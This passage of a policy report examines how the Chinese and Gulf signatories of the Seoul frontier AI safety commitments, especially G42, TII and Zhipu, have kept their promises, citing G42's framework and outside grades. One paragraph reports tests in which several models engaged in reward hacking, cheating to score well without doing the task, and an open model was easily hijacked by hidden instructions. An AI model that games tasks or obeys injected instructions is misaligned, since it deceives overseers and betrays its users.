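Nobody outside the administration seems sure what "becoming a US company" would involve. Lawyers and other experts told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause in an export rule. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become majority-owned by American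 investors. By November 2026, G42 would say only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and kept its opportunities under review.

American ownership could damage part of G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing power that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use while keeping legal control of their data. An American company has to hand over data to American law enforcement under a warrant, wherever it stores that data. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch.

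The stated reasons for the chip decisions may not be the only ones. The Hindustan Times reported that, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats called this a conflict of interest, which the White House denied. An American official said that the UAE had proved its reliability by fighting alongside the United States against Iran. It is debatable how much the war, the money and the controls on diversion to China each mattered, but there is so far no public evidence that a safety pledge influenced the decisions.

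### A state institute with an open model

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body that sets the emirate's research policy. It therefore answers to the state rather than to shareholders, and does not need to make money from its models. It released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and the much larger Falcon 180B that September, and let anyone download both.

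National ambition explains a lot about these releases. According to Confino, the UAE's cabinet approved an AI strategy in 2019 that aims to make the country a world leader in AI research. A small country can get noticed quickly by giving away one of the world's biggest models, since researchers everywhere will try it and talk about where it came from. The same wish for recognition would make signing in Seoul attractive, because TII would be listed beside Google and OpenAI without having to match their revenue or computing power.

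TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, gave this reading some support at the time. In the UK government's announcement, she said she was delighted to join "the other global AI players" in Seoul and to help "outline the roadmap for AI". The national press presented it in the same way. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) put the two Abu Dhabi names before the American ones.

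Aaraj also said that trustworthiness and safety had to stay "at the core of the technology's development", but in the same statement she promised to keep releasing TII's language models openly. The Seoul commitments could require a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private, and she did not say what TII would do then.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which had a policy of open release, may have signed so readily because it did not expect ever to have to withhold a model. Eight days before the Seoul announcement, it had released Falcon 2, whose main model had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in Falcon 180B. A developer moving towards smaller models could reasonably expect that a promise to stop at a threshold would not affect its work. This is a guess about TII's reasoning.

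Access to chips explains TII's signature less well than G42's. TII depended on American hardware, since it trained the large Falcon models on Amazon's cloud, but it was not selling off Chinese assets to satisfy Washington. The July 2026 rule also does not name TII. It lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive chips without a licence, but excludes state-owned corporations and grantees. TII's access would presumably depend on whether it counts as an agency, not on whether it signed at Seoul.

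### Did the signatures win trust?

The argument that the Gulf signatories were buying trust is usually left as a hint. Applied to G42 and Washington, where it is strongest, it has four premises:

1. G42 needed something that the American government controlled.
2. American officials were reluctant to grant it because they distrusted G42.
3. A promise about severe risks from frontier models would reduce that distrust.
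4. G42's leaders expected this and signed for that reason.

The first two premises are well supported by Xiao's own statements, Gallagher's letter and the long lobbying campaign for chips.

The third explanation is weak. American officials were worried that chips, data and know-how would reach China, and the Seoul commitments do not cover suppliers, shareholders or the customers who rent a data centre. The commitments address those worries only where the signatories affirm the practice of protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Officials worried about Chinese spies might have welcomed that, but they would have found the Microsoft agreement much more reassuring because it was binding and dealt directly with Chinese equipment.

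The fourth premise concerns what G42 believed, so it could be true even if the third is false, since companies often make gestures that fail to impress anyone. The timing supports it slightly, because G42 signed at the end of six months in which almost everything it did in public seemed designed to reassure the United States. G42 (2025) also listed its partnerships with Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies when it announced its framework in February 2025. But when G42 set out to reassure Washington a year later, it offered to track chips, so by then, at least, it knew what the Americans were asking for.

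Timing was another problem for any such plan. The Biden administration had backed the Seoul Declaration and set up an AI safety institute, so its officials were the most likely to give G42 credit for a safety pledge. Most of the political appointees among them had left by the time Washington approved the chips.

The British government clearly valued the signatures. Its press release advertised a pledge spanning "North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East", and it could not have mentioned the Middle East without the Abu Dhabi signatories. The release's opening lines named two of the sixteen signatories, Zhipu and TII, as examples. But Britain had no AI chips to grant. It could offer a place on the list and some praise, so for Britain the argument about trust becomes an argument that G42 and TII signed for prestige.

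**Prestige** explains TII's decision to sign well and G42's reasonably well. In the British announcement, G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, said the company was "proud to join this coalition", though companies often say such things at summits. EnterpriseAM's reporting suggests that status matters a good deal to the people behind G42. Becoming American would damage the idea that a Gulf company outside the two AI superpowers could be a major player at the frontier, so the choice would be harder for G42 than for a company that cared only about chips.

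The signatures may also reflect **a habit of joining such initiatives**. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The UAE's government had also signed the Bletchley Declaration and would sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, so the two developers were following their state's line. Zhipu had no Chinese government signature at Seoul to follow. Following the state may be the main reason TII signed, since it is a government institute.

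Neither G42 nor TII joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a second company pledge at Seoul that asked for less than the safety commitments did. This is some evidence that they did not sign the commitments out of habit, since organisations that sign whatever they are offered would probably have signed the pledge too. The evidence is only modest, because the organisers may never have approached anyone in Abu Dhabi.

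**Real concern about the risks** has the least support in the evidence from the time of signing. Evtimov and Aaraj both spoke of safety, but neither named a danger that worried them or mentioned the promise to stop. There is no record of either organisation's head making a statement comparable to the Beijing statement that Zhipu's chief executive had signed in March. G42 later published a framework that covers biological and cyber risks, while TII missed its deadline. G42's framework might reflect concern, but a company that wanted American trust would also have written one.

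G42 probably signed because it was already remaking itself as a partner that Americans could trust, its new investor was signing too, and the pledge required almost nothing beyond what it had accepted in April. TII probably signed because the UAE wanted a place among the countries that make advanced AI, and it had earned that place with the Falcon models.

Better evidence could overturn either judgement. Letters or drafts from April and May 2024 would show whether Microsoft or American officials asked G42 to sign, and the full text of the assurance agreement might show that G42 had to follow such standards anyway. A chip licence that cited G42's safety framework would be direct evidence that the pledge had helped the company get chips. The guest list for the business pledge would show whether the two Abu Dhabi developers turned it down. A refusal would weaken the argument that they signed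 the Seoul commitments out of habit.

A developer would show concern about risk by giving up something it values to reduce that risk. If TII withheld a Falcon model because outsiders could strip out its safeguards, it would be giving up the openness that made it famous, and neither prestige nor habit would easily explain that choice. G42's motives may become clearer after April 2027. If it becomes an American company with secure access to chips, it will have much less reason to reassure Washington, and the need for chips will be a less plausible explanation for any money it still spends on testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

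## What have the Chinese and Gulf signatories published since?

Of the five Chinese and Gulf signatories, only G42 appears to have published a safety framework by late 2026. It did so on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit began. Zhipu and TII had almost nine months before the summit to write one, while MiniMax and 01.AI joined the day after G42 published.

G42 made further promises in its framework about outside reviews and yearly reports, but has kept only some of them. Zhipu has no framework but does some safety work under Chinese rules. There is much less public information about the other three signatories.

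### G42's thresholds

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The framework centres on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which G42 must add safeguards. METR, which quotes the document at length, lists biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as the two areas the thresholds cover.

A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating parts of the work. It also crosses the threshold if it could help design a new weapon with much greater potential for damage. G42 also promised to develop measures for biological design tools, which are specialised models that work on things like proteins, but noted that there was less research to draw on.

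This is a reasonable answer to paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, which requires examples of situations that would cross a threshold. The example of the beginner and the weapon is easy to picture, but the passage contains no test score, so an outsider could not use it to decide whether a particular model had crossed the threshold.

The cyber threshold is vaguer. In the framework's initial list, it covers capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Almost any good coding model could do that to some degree, so the threshold's effect depends largely on how G42 tests its models and what result it treats as too dangerous. G42's website describes the danger more narrowly, as enabling automated cyberattacks.

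G42 has also described its own thresholds inconsistently. In the press release announcing the framework, it claimed clear thresholds for a third danger, "autonomous decision-making risks". METR's list for G42 does not include it, and G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". Anyone who read only the press release would think G42 had already covered loss of control over AI systems, which it had only described as a possible addition.

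### Eight levels of safeguards

G42 has two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. Deployment levels are meant to stop users from misusing a model, and security levels are meant to stop people from stealing it. G42 summarises them as follows.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk, so open release is possible |
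| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, phased release, adversarial testing | Encryption, access controls shared among several parties, "zero-trust" architecture |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum security measures |

("Zero-trust" means that a computer system checks every request, even one from inside the company.)

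The two scales are separate because misuse by customers and theft of the weights require different protections. Prompt filtering makes it harder for a customer to get weapons advice from a hosted model, but has no effect once someone has stolen the weights. Encryption and access controls protect the weights, but do not stop customers from asking dangerous questions.

The security scale also partly answers the question of when a company may put a model's weights online, which the Seoul text left open. G42 mentions open release only at level 1. Publishing the weights of a model that needs level 2 protection against theft would defeat the purpose of that protection, so on a natural reading G42 may publish weights only if it considers them harmless in anyone's hands. This could conflict with the position of its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who said in July 2026 that "frontier open models are essential",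 as Combs reported. If G42 built a model that crossed its biological threshold, it would have to either withhold the weights or depart from its framework.

G42 promised that if a model approaches a threshold, the company will add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its deployment. METR found that the framework also sets conditions for halting both deployment and development. METR compared company frameworks on nine elements, including thresholds, security for model weights and the timing of tests, and G42's contained all nine. However, METR had helped G42 write the framework, and it checked whether each element was present but did not assess its quality.

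### Who decides at G42

G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee its models' compliance, its safety protocols and its response to incidents. It named four people, all from within the company: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI.

Jackson, who chaired the board, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 subsidiary behind the Jais models. He therefore had a business interest in releasing models that the board might have to block. Many companies have such conflicts, and nothing suggests that he handled his badly. But the conflict made the promised external reviews more important, since nobody on the board could be independent of G42.

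By October 2025 the board had become a committee with wider responsibilities. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, which approves frontier models and other sensitive uses of AI. G42 did not name the committee's members.

The new procedure is stricter than the Seoul text in one respect. G42 assesses a project's risks before development begins, whereas at Seoul the companies promised risk assessments before training only "as appropriate". G42 escalates frontier models to this committee. If the committee finds the risk too high, the developers must work with the responsible AI team to reduce it, and if they cannot, "the project does not proceed".

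A business leader at G42 who expects to break its general responsible AI policy can apply in advance for an exception, which the company may grant for a limited period. G42 did not explain whether an exception could ever apply to a frontier threshold, and an outside reviewer should ask about that early.

### The reviews and reports that G42 promised

At the launch, G42 promised annual external reviews and a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". It published the report eight months later, in October 2025. The report is about 40 pages long, and G42 committed to updating it every year.

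In its October report, G42 wrote that "we will conduct annual external governance audits", repeating its promise from February. It referred readers to later pages for details, but those pages mostly explain why auditing is valuable and mention that efforts are under way. G42 named no auditor and gave no date. The first audit would have been due by about February 2026, a year after the original promise, and G42 does not appear to have announced one since.

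G42 also left out the results that would show whether its thresholds work in practice. It reported no score for any model on biology or offensive cyber tasks. It did report that 92 per cent of full-time staff had taken basic training on AI risks, and that outside suppliers of AI had to answer more than forty questions. These are sensible measures, but they do not show whether a G42 model can help somebody make a weapon.

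This omission is odd because G42 had already built a tool to produce such results. In February 2025 it launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform for measuring models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The October report's section on G42's role in evaluating AI presents leaderboards for clinical models and Arabic text but doesn't mention the X-Risks one. The closest it comes is a short passage on new tests with misinformation and security-related prompts, which G42 described as "still developing".

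The same gap makes it difficult to judge the models that G42 has worked on since it signed. In the transparency report, G42 wrote that one of its training programmes had contributed 14 billion tokens (fragments of text) of Arabic and two Gulf dialects to Jais. It did not report any test of the enlarged model against the framework's thresholds, though it may well have run such tests without publishing the results. G42 was adding information on responsible AI to its model cards, the short documents that describe a model to its users, so disclosure for individual models may improve.

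G42's models may be too weak to be dangerous, but that would be a poor reason not to publish test results. Results showing that a model is not dangerous are the easiest to publish, because they give criminals nothing to use and would show that someone had run the tests. The Seoul exception for information that would increase risk hardly applies to a report that a model failed a biology test.

G42's progress on internal governance also looks slow against its own timetable. Its framework has three phases. G42 planned to set up governance structures, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities in the first six months, and to scale up red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. In month eight, the Executive Council, its highest body for responsible AI, had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which sounds as though it had not yet started. G42 had only recently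 set up a register of all its models and was still putting its incident-reporting procedures in place.

In fairness to G42, these passages are informative because the company disclosed unfinished work that it could have left out.

In February 2026 G42 signed a preliminary agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells software for governing AI. The two will work on risk monitoring, policy design and training for governments and businesses in developing countries. Essaid (2026), in *G42 and Credo AI partner to embed 'Responsible AI' across Global South*, presents the deal largely as a response to biased and unfair AI systems, a different problem from the severe risks in the Seoul text. By then Jackson was G42's group chief AI officer. In its announcement, G42 cited the framework, the transparency report and a Responsible AI Compendium among its publications.

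G42's second annual transparency report was due around October 2026 and does not appear to have been published yet, though a delay of a few weeks would mean little. G42 still presents the 2025 edition on its website.

### How SaferAI scored the framework

The most detailed outside assessment of G42's document is SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers scored the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

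- risk identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes the thresholds and how the company justifies them;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and whether the company checks that they work;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who oversees them and who audits the company.

Two researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency between companies. A framework got 0 if it never mentioned a practice, 25 if it partly addressed it, and 100 if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than loose ones such as "we may consider".

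The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. G42 came third with 24 per cent. The researchers chose a demanding standard, and calculated that a company matching its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach only 54 per cent.

| Group of criteria | G42 | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% |
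| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% |

G42 ranks high because of its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. It was close to the middle on everything else. Without governance, its average across the other three groups is about 20 per cent, and it falls to fifth. The researchers scored only the text of each framework, so they could credit a promised audit whether or not it took place. G42 therefore scored best in the area where its later record is most doubtful.

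G42 had a few smaller points in its favour. It was one of only three companies to score above 10 per cent for explaining why it had left some risks out. G42 and Amazon also suggested that red-teaming might reveal unforeseen dangers, although no company committed to a process for finding them.

SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclosed in a footnote. An organisation that grades a document it advised on may favour its own advice. But the advice may also have been good, in which case the framework should score better on a specialist's checklist. The researchers published their reasons for each score, so a sceptic can check G42's marks against the text, though it would be better if someone who had no part in the drafting did so.

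The study is also limited for all twelve companies because the researchers checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining its threshold clearly even if it set the threshold far too high.

### What Zhipu does instead

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviewed nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and found that Zhipu had no published framework, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. It also contains the best outside account of what Zhipu does have.

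Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to return the institute's survey, which had 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and frameworks. The institute's reviewers, a panel of seven academics and policy experts, considered Zhipu more transparent than Alibaba and DeepSeek. They credited it with some safety research built into its products, some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and some protection against threats from models it uses internally.

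Zhipu can handle incidents and protects its internal systems, so it has begun to implement paragraphs III and VI of the Seoul commitments, which deal with safeguards and internal responsibilities. But it lacks the thresholds described in paragraph II, and it has not told the public what result would make one of its models too dangerous to release. The panel gave it an F for risk assessment.

The reviewers thought that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than the company's own initiative. They harshly described deferring to government guidance as a strategy for very advanced AI as "complete passivity". They gave Alibaba the same advice, word for word, so they may have been grading the Chinese system as much as the company. The panel was not entirely Western. It included Zeng Yi, who had defended the superintelligence statement in China Daily, but the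 institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Whether the deference is a fair substitute depends on what Chinese regulators require, which is quite a lot. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a developer that offers the public a service that could influence opinion has to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. It must also show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025 adds detailed tests for 31 categories of risk, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

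American developers faced nothing comparable before a launch in 2024. But Zhang and colleagues found that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than preventing catastrophes. This difference particularly matters for open-weight developers. A content test measures how often a model refuses forbidden questions. It does not measure what the model can do after someone has trained the refusals away, which a company following a Seoul-style framework would have reason to test.

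Chinese institutions have started to look at capabilities too. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It judged two of them to be high risk, though Zhang and colleagues do not identify which. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get the models to produce complete attack code, which is close to what G42's cyber threshold covers.

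That test shows that a Chinese body can examine Zhipu's models for a danger covered by the Seoul commitments. It does not fulfil Zhipu's promise, because CAICT chose the test and the risk levels, and Zhipu had not committed to act if a model did badly. Chinese regulators may have a good deal of information about GLM models that foreigners cannot read, but that does not replace a public framework.

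Zhipu could also have adapted a Chinese framework for GLM, so a lack of Chinese examples is not a good excuse. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to adopt. It has yellow lines, at which a developer adds protection and oversight, and red lines, at which it may have to restrict further development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and the framework recommends particular biology tests for measuring how close a model is to it. The framework was published five months after the Paris deadline, but almost a year before the institute's cutoff for evidence.

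Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory for frontier developers. They argue that the policies fit China's existing emergency system, which starts with prevention and monitoring, because a developer's tests would serve as an early warning. If Beijing accepted the proposal, Zhipu would have to write much the same document it promised in Seoul, but for its own government. That requirement would probably give Zhipu a stronger reason to write it than the summit did.

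Companies that have one kind of safety document don't necessarily have another. Zhipu has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but no safety framework, while G42 has a framework but was still planning to align itself with the ISO standard in October 2025.

### Why Zhipu's missing framework matters more now

When Zhipu signed in May 2024, a missing threshold was mostly a problem in principle. By 2026, AI systems had begun to do some of the things the thresholds were meant to catch. The Future of Life Institute reports in its introduction to the index that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

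Anthropic kept control of that model. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the release suspended on national security grounds. Such an order would have come too late for an open-weight model.

People were already using GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, for serious security work by July 2026. Combs reported that Hugging Face, the website through which most developers share such models, ran it to analyse an intrusion. This defensive use is a good argument for openness, since the victim of an attack could run a capable model without depending on another company. But the skills needed to understand an intrusion overlap with those needed to carry one out, so a model good enough for Hugging Face's investigators should have a published cyber test.

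Zhipu's lag behind the leading American developers gives defenders time. If a closed model became able to break into well-protected company networks in January, and an open-weight model reached the same level a hypothetical eight months later, software makers would have until September to use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses in their products. After that, anyone could obtain a model capable of the same attacks.

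Trailing the frontier postpones the problem by the length of the gap. It also weakens the argument that a trailing developer has nothing to assess because its models are not frontier models. An ability to write cyberattacks that leading models had eight months earlier is still dangerous if many organisations have not patched their software, and many take longer than that to do so. It is sensible for an open-weight developer to set a threshold while it can see from a more advanced closed model what is coming, and Zhipu has been able to do so for more than two years.

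*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the control of AI, including the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release. The MPs warned that open-weight models create "new concerns of different uncontrolled harms". If Zhipu published a threshold, outsiders could compare it with test results and object before the company released its next set of weights, though this would not remove the MPs' concerns.

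### TII, MiniMax and 01.AI

None of these three had published a framework when SaferAI's researchers listed the signatories without one. The researchers updated that list after February 2026. METR had already recorded all three as having no framework soon after the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute's index does not cover them, so they receive less outside scrutiny than Zhipu.

TII has the weakest excuse for not publishing a framework. It signed at Seoul, has the Abu Dhabi government's backing, and could have asked G42, which is in the same city, how to write one. METR and SaferAI helped G42 meet the deadline and might have helped TII too.

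TII released Falcon 2 under terms based on the Apache 2.0 licence, a common permissive software licence, with an acceptable use policy that tells users what they may not do with the model. The policy may give TII grounds for complaint against a company that breaks the rules openly, but it is of little use against an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights and intends to commit a crime.

A licence also applies too late. TII's Seoul promise was about its own decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, which it has already made by the time a user reads the licence. A framework for Falcon could be short, particularly if the models are small. TII could name the biology and cyber tests it runs on a copy of the model with the refusals removed, give the score above which it would keep the weights private, and publish the results with each release.

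MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the deadline, which gave them an excuse for missing it, but that excuse is weak more than a year and a half later. The domestic Chinese pledge did not replace the framework they owed under the Seoul commitments.

As an open-weight developer, 01.AI has the same problem as TII and Zhipu. MiniMax's character chatbots raise more everyday concerns, such as users becoming too attached to them, which a Seoul framework need not cover. MiniMax would still have to explain how it tests its general-purpose models for severe risks. Either company could give outsiders something to check by publishing a short document that argues its models fall short of the frontier and states what result would change that conclusion.

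SaferAI's researchers noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. The four late signatories have so far published none either, but unlike those two companies, they made a promise they can be held to.

### Promises and evidence

| Promise | Evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42: publish a framework before the Paris summit | Published on 6 February 2025 | Kept |
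| G42: set thresholds and conditions for stopping | METR found both in the framework; the thresholds cover biological and cyber risks | Kept on paper |
| G42: publish annual transparency reports | One report, October 2025 | Kept once; second report due |
| G42: hold annual external reviews | Still a future plan in October 2025; no auditor named | No sign of a review |
| G42: test models for dangerous capabilities | X-Risks Leaderboard launched; no biological or cyber results in the transparency report | Unconfirmed |
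| Zhipu: publish a framework | Future of Life Institute found none by 3 June 2026 | Overdue |
| Zhipu: define risk thresholds | Some incident response and internal protections; CAICT tested code models against its own risk levels | No public thresholds |
| TII: publish a framework | Missing from METR's and SaferAI's lists of published frameworks; Falcon 2 has an acceptable use policy | Overdue |
| MiniMax: publish a framework | Missing from the same lists | Overdue |
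| 01.AI: publish a framework | Missing from the same lists | Overdue |

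## Is their record worse than that of Western signatories?

Their record on publishing safety frameworks is worse, though the numbers are small. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, compared with one of the two Gulf organisations and eleven of the other fifteen signatories.

| Home country | Signatories | Published by December 2025 | No full framework |
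|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | Inflection AI, IBM |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | none |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | TII |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Mistral and Inflection had published nothing. IBM and Samsung are partial cases because, according to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. METR (2025) had earlier called these "similar documents" in a March 2025 footnote. If these count, thirteen of the fifteen had published something.

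The table also divides fairly well between American signatories and the rest. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Naver, Cohere and G42). Mistral and Samsung, like Zhipu, had not published one, so "Western" may be the wrong word for the companies that had.

Neither way of dividing the signatories proves much. If chance had decided which eight signatories failed to publish, all three Chinese companies would be among them about 5 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because anyone who searches six countries for a pattern has a good chance of finding one. A single framework from Zhipu would also raise the Chinese publication rate from zero to a third.

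The four late signatories make a fairer comparison because they all had three days to meet the deadline. Magic had a policy on METR's list by early 2025. Nvidia was not yet on the list but published one later. MiniMax and 01.AI have not published one, so the two American companies did better.

The total still appears to be twelve in late 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu and Mistral had no framework as of 3 June, and none of the other six is known to have produced one since. Companies that had already published frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026.

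Counting published frameworks also overstates how well some signatories complied. In METR's December comparison, only six of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting both deployment and development, as the stop commitment requires. Five belonged to American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and the sixth to G42, of Abu Dhabi. By this stricter test, six of the twenty signatories had met that commitment. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had published frameworks without capability thresholds.

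### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies against fixed standards on 37 indicators in six areas. Not every reviewer graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul |
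|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | yes |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | yes |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | no |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | yes |

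(The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, but a passage of its text gives it a C+ for the same score.)

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, so there is a gap here too. But xAI, which has published a framework, scored below Zhipu and Alibaba, which have not. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the three failing companies come from three continents, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

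Mistral is the Western signatory most similar to Zhipu. Both are start-ups from outside the United States that release open-weight models, and both signed in May 2024 and missed the deadline. Zhipu scored more than twice as high as Mistral and answered the institute's survey, which Mistral did not.

The current harms area is the most interesting for this comparison because it covers how models behave and what damage they have done, as well as their safeguards. Zhipu and Alibaba got a C- in this area and Meta a D-. Reviewers marked Meta down partly over child safety, after a jury finding that cost it $375 million. They also warned that passing safety benchmarks shows little more than basic competence, so the C- is modest praise. Zhipu did better than Meta on current harms but much worse on testing for dangerous capabilities, which is the subject of the Seoul commitments.

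Signing the Seoul commitments does not seem to have improved Zhipu's grade for safety frameworks. Alibaba, which never signed, received the same grade. Reviewers raised both companies' grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams.

Separate tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, suggest that openness matters more than nationality for some kinds of bad behaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and the Chinese start-up Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Closed models also did badly, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in 62.8 per cent of cases. Nvidia, which has a published framework, had the open model that was easiest of all to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was processing.

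### How far to trust the grades

Six of the seven reviewers work at Western institutions, and the seventh, Zeng Yi, is at Renmin University in Beijing. The institute tried to compensate by giving the panel a summary of Chinese regulation, but reviewers who know American companies well may still recognise good practice more easily when it resembles what those companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised a different worry, that the institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers share that concern. This could make the grades harsh, but it should not make them harsher for Chinese companies than for others.

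The evidence is mostly what companies chose to make public, and the institute could not verify it. A developer that tests carefully but shares the results only with its government would look the same as one that does no testing. This probably hurts Chinese companies more, since regulators are their main audience. The institute also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because almost no companies disclose this.

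Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect the missing answers. Two of the four are Western, so failing to respond does not seem specific to Chinese developers.

Some indicators are problematic for other reasons. One gives credit for reporting to a G7 scheme, though the institute notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Two others give credit for answering the institute's survey and endorsing its superintelligence statement. These should have helped Zhipu, which answered the survey and whose chief executive endorsed the statement, but it still got only a D for information sharing.

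Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. The complaint has some merit, and Zhipu could make it too. But customers can't write a developer's safety framework for it. Meta's framework covers what adversaries could do with an open-weight model by training it further, which shows that open-weight developers can publish one.

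### Western companies loosened their promises to pause

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. These are four of the six companies that METR had credited with setting conditions for halting both development and deployment.

Anthropic's change was the most conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues record that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. A later version of the policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. The board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major part. Zhang and colleagues also cite METR's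 policy director, who feared that without clear thresholds, danger would be able to rise in small steps without ever obliging anyone to stop.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025, published two months after the Paris summit, allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models. If it does so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

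The evidence on the other two is weaker. The institute's summary states as a finding that all four retreated, but its detailed text attributes the judgements on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. That reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid. In July 2025 Meta's framework still promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. Meta published a new framework in April 2026.

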